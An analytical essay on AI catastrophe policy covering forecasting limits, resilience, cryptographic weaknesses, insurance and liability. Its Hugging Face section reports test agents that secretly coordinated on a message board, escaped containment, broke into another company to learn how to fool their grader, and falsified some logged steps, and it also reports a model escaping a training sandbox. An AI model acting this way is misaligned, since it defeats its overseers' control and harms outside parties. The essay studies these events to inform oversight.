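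They are at least as concerned that a halt would end too soon. A government that suspected a secret project elsewhere might decide that building its own superintelligence was the lesser danger and withdraw from the agreement. Development would then restart after trust had broken down, with years of new chips available and perhaps no solution to the problem that had led governments to stop.

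## Resilience as a substitute for prediction

One response to the fear that nobody will see a catastrophe coming is to halt AI development. Another is to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm without having predicted its source. With this approach, development continues, and people work on defences that would help no matter what goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are prominent advocates of it. Their argument begins with the forecasts that other policies rely on.

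### Why extinction estimates may be unusable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a risk estimate that nobody can justify to a sceptic. A car insurer can justify its estimates with records of many similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as one, but neither helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

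A tested theory can make up for a missing record of past catastrophes. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. Extrapolating from the growing list of AI incidents would work only if the same mechanism produces small and large failures, a premise that Sornette rejects for dragon kings.

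Without a record or a theory, forecasters have to use their judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among especially skilled forecasters was 0.38%. The AI expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least 100 times the figure from the skilled forecaster at the 25th percentile.

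Track records can't settle whose estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Because the two would differ only on rare events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. The score's penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is also infinite, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

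This is a strong argument against treating Irving's 50%, or any similar figure, as a measurement. It is less useful for deciding what governments should do, because a probability that nobody can estimate is not necessarily small. Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on AI development and add that such limits would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay objected that someone who can't estimate the risk can't confidently say what would raise it. The objection is sound for this essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave their supporting argument for a later essay.

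They also put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, who must justify their estimates because they are asking the state to limit what others may do. Taleb and his co-authors put the burden on whoever proposes a potentially ruinous action. Both arguments start from ignorance of the probability but lead to opposite policies, so ignorance alone is not a reason to prefer either policy.

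### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They described some in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a powerful but ordinary invention, like electricity. They recommend that governments protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts, help defenders adopt AI and require companies to report incidents. They also recommend placing many defences close to where the harm occurs. For example, an email provider can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI model wrote them. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because many users would then depend on the same systems and be exposed to the same flaws.

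None of these policies requires knowing when a catastrophe will happen or how likely it is. Planners don't have to know what will threaten a system, but they do have to know which systems are worth protecting, since an email filter doesn't help when the power grid fails.

The reader who objected to the essay also asked that policies help if the risk is high. Incident reporting meets that requirement. Wide access to powerful models is harder to justify, because it gives more people the means of defence but might also give one more person the means to cause ruin. A policy that seems safe under every estimate of the risk may therefore be safe only if the risk is low.

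### Kolt's five principles

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) proposes using law to prepare for "algorithmic black swans", which are high-impact harms from the widespread use of unsafe AI. For example, automated systems could subtly change the values of millions of people. Kolt argues that companies have little reason to prevent such harms, because society as a whole bears them, and that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed more immediate harms.

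Kolt uses "black swan" more loosely than Taleb, for whom such an event must lie outside expectations. The harms Kolt describes in advance are no longer outside the expectations of anyone who has read the article. Kolt also counts the Covid pandemic as a black swan, while noting that Taleb disagrees.

Kolt sets out five principles for regulators. The rules in the table illustrate how a regulator might apply them and are not Kolt's own proposals.

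| Principle | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | Developers test unreleased models for the ability to break encryption and report the results to the government |
| Diversification | Regulators combine tests before release, incident reports and backup systems, so that no single safeguard has to work |
| Scalability | A company that runs more AI agents must monitor more of them, with automated tools if it lacks the staff |
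| Experimentation | Regulators try a new rule for a year, and it lapses unless the results justify renewing it |
| Recalibrating risk | A cost-benefit study must include the worst plausible outcome as well as the likeliest one |

Anticipation is a form of prediction. In the example, somebody has to think of testing for codebreaking before a model can break codes. This requires less of the regulator than a full forecast, which would also give a date. Recalibrating risk also takes some foresight, because someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible.

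Diversification works only if the safeguards fail separately. Suppose each of three safeguards misses a danger 20% of the time. All three miss it only 0.8% of the time if the misses are independent, but 20% of the time if the safeguards all rest on the same mistaken belief about what AI can do. People are most likely to share a mistaken belief when the danger is a black swan. In that case, a backup system that works regardless of what caused the failure is more useful than another test for known dangers.

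### Safety that improves under stress

Taleb calls something antifragile if shocks improve it, and resilient if it withstands them unchanged. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety to become antifragile. They object that developers usually test a model against a fixed set of dangers before releasing it, while attackers keep inventing new ones. People often find new jailbreaks within days of a developer's fix.

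The thing that should improve is people's understanding of what can go wrong, and with it the decisions they make. Jin and Lee measure the shortfall as a "robustness gap":

$$\Delta(t) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)$$

Here $V$ is how well a plan works in the real world, $\pi^*$ is the best possible plan, and $\pi_t$ is the plan that looks best given what people believe at time $t$.

Suppose a grid operator must choose between two control systems. An AI controller saves 10 units in a normal year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that loses 2,000 units, so on average it loses about 10 units a year. An older system reliably saves 5 units a year. An operator who doesn't know about the blackouts chooses the AI controller, and the robustness gap is about 15 units a year. If a simulation reveals the danger, the operator can close the gap by switching to the older system.

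Stress tests can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but deciding what to do about it may still require a rough probability. An operator who learns of the blackouts but puts their probability at 0.1% still expects the AI controller to save about 8 units a year, and so keeps it. The older system looks better only if the operator's estimate is above about 0.25%.

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if the average gap falls over repeated rounds of testing and revision, and fragile if it grows. They want developers to cause failures deliberately in simulations or closed test environments, where people can recover from them. They also suggest a shared register of AI flaws, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, and benchmarks that change as attackers find new methods.

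Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI safety as a whole. Jin and Lee cite partial examples, such as benchmarks to which people keep adding questions that fool current models. They say that designing methods that systematically shrink the gap is an open problem, and they accept that no method can guarantee success when conditions change unpredictably or attackers adapt quickly.

Progress is also hard to measure, because calculating the gap requires knowledge of the real world, including dangers nobody has found. Jin and Lee would let developers substitute the best model of the world they can build. The measured gap could then fall to zero while an undiscovered danger remained as large as before.

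They also claim too much when they call black swans inevitable. One of their theorems proves that in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, a person *could* hold mistaken beliefs that lead to disaster, but not that developers hold such beliefs.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, the most common methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. The American standards agency, NIST, therefore invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published its first main post-quantum standards in 2024.

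The old methods then turned out to have another weakness. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

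The companies did not name the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The White House cyber office and two security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in their joint statement (ONCD, NSA, and CISA (2026)).

Organisations that had switched because they feared quantum computers were therefore also protected against these discoveries. Preparation for one threat worked against another, as advocates of resilience hope it will. But that preparation began with a forecast about quantum computers. The first standards took eight years to produce, so a few months' notice from an AI company would not have been enough.

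The quantum-resistant replacements might also have failed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) adds that the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its algorithms, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. In that case, migrating early would have given little protection.

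For this reason, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness by agility rather than by faith in any one algorithm. An agile system lets its owner replace an algorithm quickly, whatever the reason it failed. The NSA, which protects America's classified systems, tells their owners to leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms (NSA, 2026). Agility comes closer than the new standards to resilience without a forecast, though it still requires a sound replacement.

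Advance notice mattered because many organisations had not finished switching. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the industry thought it had much more time, and a rushed migration could take important systems down. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They have that time only if no attacker finds the same weaknesses first.

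Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that AI companies would find algorithms that break cryptography already in use. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies had warned hospitals, water plants and others that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies' call for resilience relied on a forecast of when the attacks would come.

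### Secrets that nobody can take back

Notice matters most for secrets, because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warns. Let $M$ be the number of years until an organisation finishes switching, $S$ the number of years its messages must stay secret, and $A$ the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. The last message sent under the old system stays safe only if

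$$M + S \le A$$

Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch to new encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years. The old encryption then has to hold for 23 years. Switching in six months only reduces this to 20.5 years. The faster switch still helps, because a hospital that sends the same number of records every month will send five sixths fewer under the old encryption, but it doesn't protect records that an adversary has already copied.

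With digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, the owner only has to replace the old method before an attacker can forge signatures, so the condition is $M \le A$. An organisation that misses the deadline can often cancel its old keys, issue new ones and repair the damage. Some devices have a signature method built into hardware that may be impossible to update, but the owner can usually replace the device. The same mathematical discovery can therefore cause recoverable harm to one system and permanent harm to another.

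### When too little survives

Many harms from AI are recoverable. Kolt describes how users of ChatGPT filled Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with answers that looked reliable but were often wrong. The site banned AI-written answers. It didn't have to predict the problem, because the forum and its moderators were still there to respond.

Recovery becomes impossible if a shock destroys the means of repair. Suppose a country needs 40% of its electricity supply to repair the rest, and each attack disables half of what is still running. The country can recover from one attack, but a second attack before the repairs are done leaves it with 25%, which is too little. If better defences limit each loss to 30%, the country can still recover after two attacks, which leave 49%, but not after a third, which leaves 34%. Investing in such defences doesn't help if the first attack still destroys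 everything.

A hostile state might try to stop repair crews from working, and so might an AI system that people no longer control. Natural disasters involve no such deliberate obstruction, so past recoveries from them may be a poor guide to recovery from a takeover.

Some preparation can turn a permanent loss into a temporary one. A hospital that keeps copies of its records offline can restore them after an attack, and one that trains staff to work without AI can keep treating patients in the meantime. Neither measure would help against human extinction or a permanent loss of control, the outcomes that most concern supporters of a halt.

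Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late. They answer that governments still need a reason to take one speculative danger more seriously than another, and they compare the risk from AI with that of an alien invasion. This is an argument against imposing burdensome restrictions now to prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe. It does not show that resilience would work if such a catastrophe occurred, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts Christiano's estimates.

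Jin and Lee's more direct answer is to learn from small failures that people can recover from before a large one happens. They would keep conventional safeguards as a safety net while testing for these failures. Their method works only if the small failures have something in common with the large one. A closed test could reveal that an AI agent deletes files carelessly, which its developer could then fix, but the test would probably not expose a system that was hiding its intentions.

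## The Hugging Face break-in: surprise or foreseeable accident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, which makes the break-in the kind of recoverable failure that Jin and Lee want developers to learn from. But people disagree about whether it was a surprise, an accident that OpenAI should have foreseen, or an early sign of something worse, and each view supports a different policy.

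### What the agents did

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

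Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve by the required method. They soon worked out how to produce the right codes by cheating, but believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but over 90% of those already established on the message board joined in.

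Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August.

### A rare combination of events

The technical report supports the first reading, that the break-in was a surprise. OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. The agents also exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about. For OpenAI's leaders, at least, the attack had much in common with a black swan.

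However, a rare combination becomes likely when a company runs enough agents. Only one agent needs to start a message board, because the others can then find it. Suppose only one in 10,000 would do so. METR says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and among 20,000 the chance that at least one would start a board is about 86%.

The board also made the agents more capable. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message, and each discovery they posted gave the next agent more to build on. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An evaluation that tests one agent at a time would not detect this feedback. Sornette associates feedback of this kind with dragon kings, although neither METR nor OpenAI uses the term.

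If nobody can predict what agents will try, the sensible policy is to contain them and be able to stop them quickly. OpenAI recommends several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw is not enough for agents to escape. But a fast stop is useful only once someone has noticed the problem. Agents first breached Hugging Face on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, an eight-day delay that a faster off switch would not have shortened.

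### California's case that OpenAI should have known

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. Much of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own account of the preceding weeks.

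| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to agents using a message board during the hacking test | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
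| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |

By the end of June, some people at OpenAI knew that agents could communicate and escape their test environment. Whether the attack was a surprise depends on the observer, as with Taleb's black swans, even within the same company. But the signs do not show that anyone expected hundreds of agents to attack another business. Bonta's case is strongest if OpenAI only had to foresee that agents would escape and do some kind of harm.

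Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it weakens the claim that the attack was unexpected, because it implies that OpenAI knew of the problem too.

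Legal liability suits this reading because it gives a company a reason to act on signs it already has. The size of the incentive is unclear. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. METR used about that much in computing credits to investigate the attack. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which could cost it far more.

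### An early point on a rising curve

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. That places the attack within the trend framing, as one incident in a progression toward worse ones.

Some of OpenAI's measurements support this. Its review of a training run that contributed to the research model found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common as training went on. OpenAI has also described a new model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its test environment, where earlier models stopped. OpenAI plotted the curve for the training run only after the attack, so nobody could have used it as a warning in July, but the company could track the same measure in future runs.

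Amodei's projection of a far more destructive swarm within 6 to 12 months extends this curve. It assumes that models will become more capable while staying about as misaligned, meaning about as likely to act against people's intentions. Capability has been rising quickly, but misalignment could change. In tests after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise its surroundings.

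More frequent use could cancel much of a hundredfold reduction in risk. If the chance that an agent starts a message board fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, a test with 20,000 agents would have a 2% chance of producing a board. Over 50 such tests, the chance of at least one board would be 63%.

METR's investigation cannot show whether the curve is real. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Nearly all the records it studied came from a single week. Someone who trusts the curve anyway has a reason to slow development, as Amodei proposes.

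### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI acted on more than one of these readings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Astra "was not involved" in the attack, so the pause was partly a response to an accident and partly the application of an if-then commitment.

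Research resumed one project at a time, as each met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

About a month later, on 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

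OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack offline environments. The models still found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, which gave OpenAI a chance to close them. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

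Most of the delay now comes before that order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Had that rule applied on 27 June, the staff on call would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. If the monitors detect the problem, the whole sequence takes about an hour, compared with eight days in July.

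### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Calling the attack a warning shot assumes that small failures resemble large ones and come before them, early enough for people to respond. The events of 2026 fit this assumption fairly well. Agents exchanged messages in May, took control of an internal service in June and attacked another company in July. The later agents relied on the same kind of unauthorised cooperation as the earlier ones. OpenAI had 46 days between 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the shared service, and the breach of Hugging Face.

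But this sequence attracts attention because it ended badly. As with Sornette's bubble forecasts, we also have to count the false alarms. If one in 80 losses of control leads to a break-in, someone who predicts a break-in after each will be wrong 79 times out of 80. Stopping a single test each time might still be worthwhile because it disrupts little, but stopping all frontier training would require a much more reliable warning.

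According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Researchers could use the log to predict which small failures would grow, then check how often they were right. The warning-shot idea would gain support if serious incidents usually followed milder ones with the same cause, and if removing that cause made serious incidents rarer. A serious incident with no precursor in a thorough log would count against it.

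A log contains only what people notice. About 7% of the records METR examined included steps that agents had falsified. The falsifications it found were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the grader. Agents that did want to deceive people might leave no sign of it in the log until they caused a catastrophe.

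Developers could check for this by instructing some agents to misbehave secretly and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch half, three real incidents would all go unnoticed one time in eight. If they catch 90%, that would happen one time in 1,000. Both figures assume that each incident is equally easy to catch and that real deception is no better hidden than planted deception, which may not hold for a more capable model. OpenAI warns that future incidents "may not resemble this one".

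### Judging foreseeability after the event

People can tell which alert mattered once they know how an accident happened. The staff on call on 27 June did not yet know, and they may have seen many similar alerts. OpenAI's own wording shows how hard it is to judge whether they should have responded sooner. In its summary of the incident, the company admits a mistake, writing that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report published the same day, it writes "could have", which admits only a missed opportunity.

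Hindsight also affects the claim that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the company had used lessons from the attack to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Catching the July attack is therefore an easy test, and a better one would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen.

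The same event can also look less predictable when it is described in more detail. Few people would have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a grader that made no such check, but many would have predicted that some agent would cheat on a test and cause trouble outside it. OpenAI's "rare and unexpected" combination is closer to the first description, and Bonta's "entirely foreseeable" is closer to the second.

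A fairer check would show the alert of 27 June, mixed with others from the same weeks, to security engineers who did not know what followed. If most of them chose to stop the test that triggered it and let the others run, the danger was visible at the time. If they chose to stop nearly all the tests or none, engineers could not have used the alert to tell this danger from ordinary trouble. Nearly all security engineers have probably heard about the Hugging Face break-in by now, so it is probably too late to run this check on it. For future incidents, companies would have to collect these judgements in advance, for example by having staff write down the probability of serious harm each time they close an alert.

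## Insurance and liability when losses cannot be estimated

Before selling a policy, an insurer has to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and it loses money if the estimates are too low. Some legal scholars therefore want to regulate AI partly through markets. Developers who had to pay for the risks they create, through insurance premiums or damages in court, would have a reason to reduce those risks. How well this works for catastrophes depends on whether anyone can estimate the rarest and largest losses.

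### How an insurer sets a premium

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is frequency times severity. If a client suffers $\lambda$ losses a year on average, and each costs $\xi$ on average, the insurer charges

$$\text{premium} = \lambda\,\xi\,(1 + c)$$

where $c$ covers expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year. With a fat tail, past losses are a poor guide to $\xi$.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a faulty AI system. The expected loss is $10,000 per company, and if $c$ is 20%, the premium is $12,000. The insurer collects $12 million a year and pays out $10 million on average. With another $8 million in reserve, it could pay 20 claims in a year, and if the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%.

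Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that one flaw makes it fail everywhere. Each company faces the same risk as before, so the expected loss is the same. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion and has $20 million, enough to pay each company two cents for every dollar lost.

Pooling works when clients usually have their bad years at different times. Taking on more clients then makes total claims steadier relative to their size. When one event hits everyone, each new client brings another premium but also another claim in the same disastrous year. The insurer could raise $1 billion from investors in advance to cover such an event, but if the investors want 5% a year for putting it at risk, clients have to pay $50 million a year on top of the expected loss of $10 million.

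### Exclusions and new cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. Courts tend to read ambiguous contracts in the policyholder's favour, so an insurer whose policy does not mention AI may have to pay for harms it did not consider when setting the premium.

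In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as quoted in Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses had become a leading concern for the industry, as the shared-model example would suggest.

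Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In July more insurers were applying to use these forms, but nobody would know how many had adopted them until policies came up for renewal. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

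Some start-ups have moved into AI insurance as large insurers pull back. S&P Global reported in February that Testudo was preparing to sell AI cover. Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor its clients' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Companies like these could build up the records needed to price cover, at least for the more common failures.

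Records from older kinds of insurance may not help much. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The article draws on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so Kenneally has an interest in showing that the old evidence is inadequate.

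These exclusions mostly affect everyday harms, because insurance already covered little catastrophic harm. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even without exclusions, no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover.

### Dark Speculation

An insurer with no record of a disaster can still start from an imagined one. American insurers already do this for terrorism, because the US Treasury requires them to estimate what they would lose in invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar process for AI, repeated many times:

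1. One group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen ($\lambda$) and what it would cost ($\xi$).
3. An agency adds the result to the estimate for events that have already happened, publishes the total and commissions the next story.

In simplified form, the expected yearly loss is

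$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\text{observed}} \lambda\,\xi \; + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose AI failures of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50 million each. Scenario writers also imagine an attack on the power grid and an engineered epidemic. Underwriters expect the attack once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion, and the epidemic once in 1,000 years at a cost of $100 billion. The expected annual loss is $100 million from the familiar failures, $200 million from the attack and $100 million from the epidemic, or $400 million in total. An analyst who looked only at past events would estimate $100 million.

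The two groups work separately so that the underwriters can judge each story sceptically. Someone who has just written a vivid story about the end of the world may overestimate its probability, while an underwriter can give it a frequency close to zero. The details in a story also help people prevent the disaster. If the story involves a terrorist getting into a laboratory, security agencies can watch laboratories.

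The history of insurance gives this idea some support. Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and came through Covid fairly well, according to Trout. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even with poor data, and fail badly when they haven't.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method leaves out events nobody has imagined, which would still be black swans to the insurer. They also say that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories, one disaster may set off others, and underwriters cannot check their estimates against a catastrophe that never happened. A misaligned AI system might choose a kind of harm nobody had imagined, so some of the stories should stay secret.

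Another difficulty is that the Treasury exercise is mainly about what an attack would cost if it happened. That makes it a precedent for estimating $\xi$ but hardly one for estimating $\lambda$, which AI experts disagree about most. Imagining more disasters does not settle how likely each one is, and the expected loss depends on that likelihood. If the underwriters expected the grid attack once in 20,000 years instead of once in 200, its contribution would fall from $200 million a year to $2 million.

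### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability seems to avoid the problem of estimating losses in advance because a court measures harm after it happens. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, does not require a forecast of the next incident. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but it can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to cover what it might owe.

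Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $20 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. It would save money by not spending $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no one could hold the company liable.

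Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, so liability gives them a reason to prevent disasters up to at least that scale. A start-up with few assets may have much less reason to. Victims usually also have to prove negligence, which courts often judge by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a company in a careless industry may owe nothing if it is no worse than its rivals. Strict liability solves this problem by making a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, but it doesn't increase the amount the company is able to pay.

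### Three remedies and what they require

Trout's 2025 article proposes compulsory insurance for the few frontier AI developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, without the usual exclusions, and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10% of that amount a year, and Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. Governments would therefore encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer and, if they did not, compel insurance companies to share the risk.

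A $2 billion policy would cover 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss. Its main purpose is to give an insurer enough at stake to inspect developers and refuse to cover careless ones. The insurer doesn't need an accurate probability of catastrophe to do this, but it does need to know which precautions reduce the danger. If it requires the wrong ones, developers could meet every condition of the policy and still be unsafe.

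Another remedy uses near misses, which are more common than catastrophes. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers strictly liable for harm from events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have". A legislature could also charge developers for the harm that nearly happened. Suppose one in 100 incidents of a certain kind does $100 billion of harm, of which the company can pay only $20 billion. Charging about $800 million for each of the 99 near misses would make up the missing $80 billion while the company can still pay. But if only one in 1,000 such incidents becomes a catastrophe, the right charge is about $80 million. The court therefore has to know this ratio as well as recognise near misses, and some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first.

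Nuclear power is insured with state backing. American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, concentrated liability on them and had the government cover losses above a limit. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects reactors and adds surcharges for weak safety. The arrangement has been profitable, but the insurers have only had to price losses up to the limit.

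Insurers seem to have priced the risk of nuclear accidents well. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. The comparison somewhat favours the insurers, because the government's report dates from 1975 and the study of premiums came two years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

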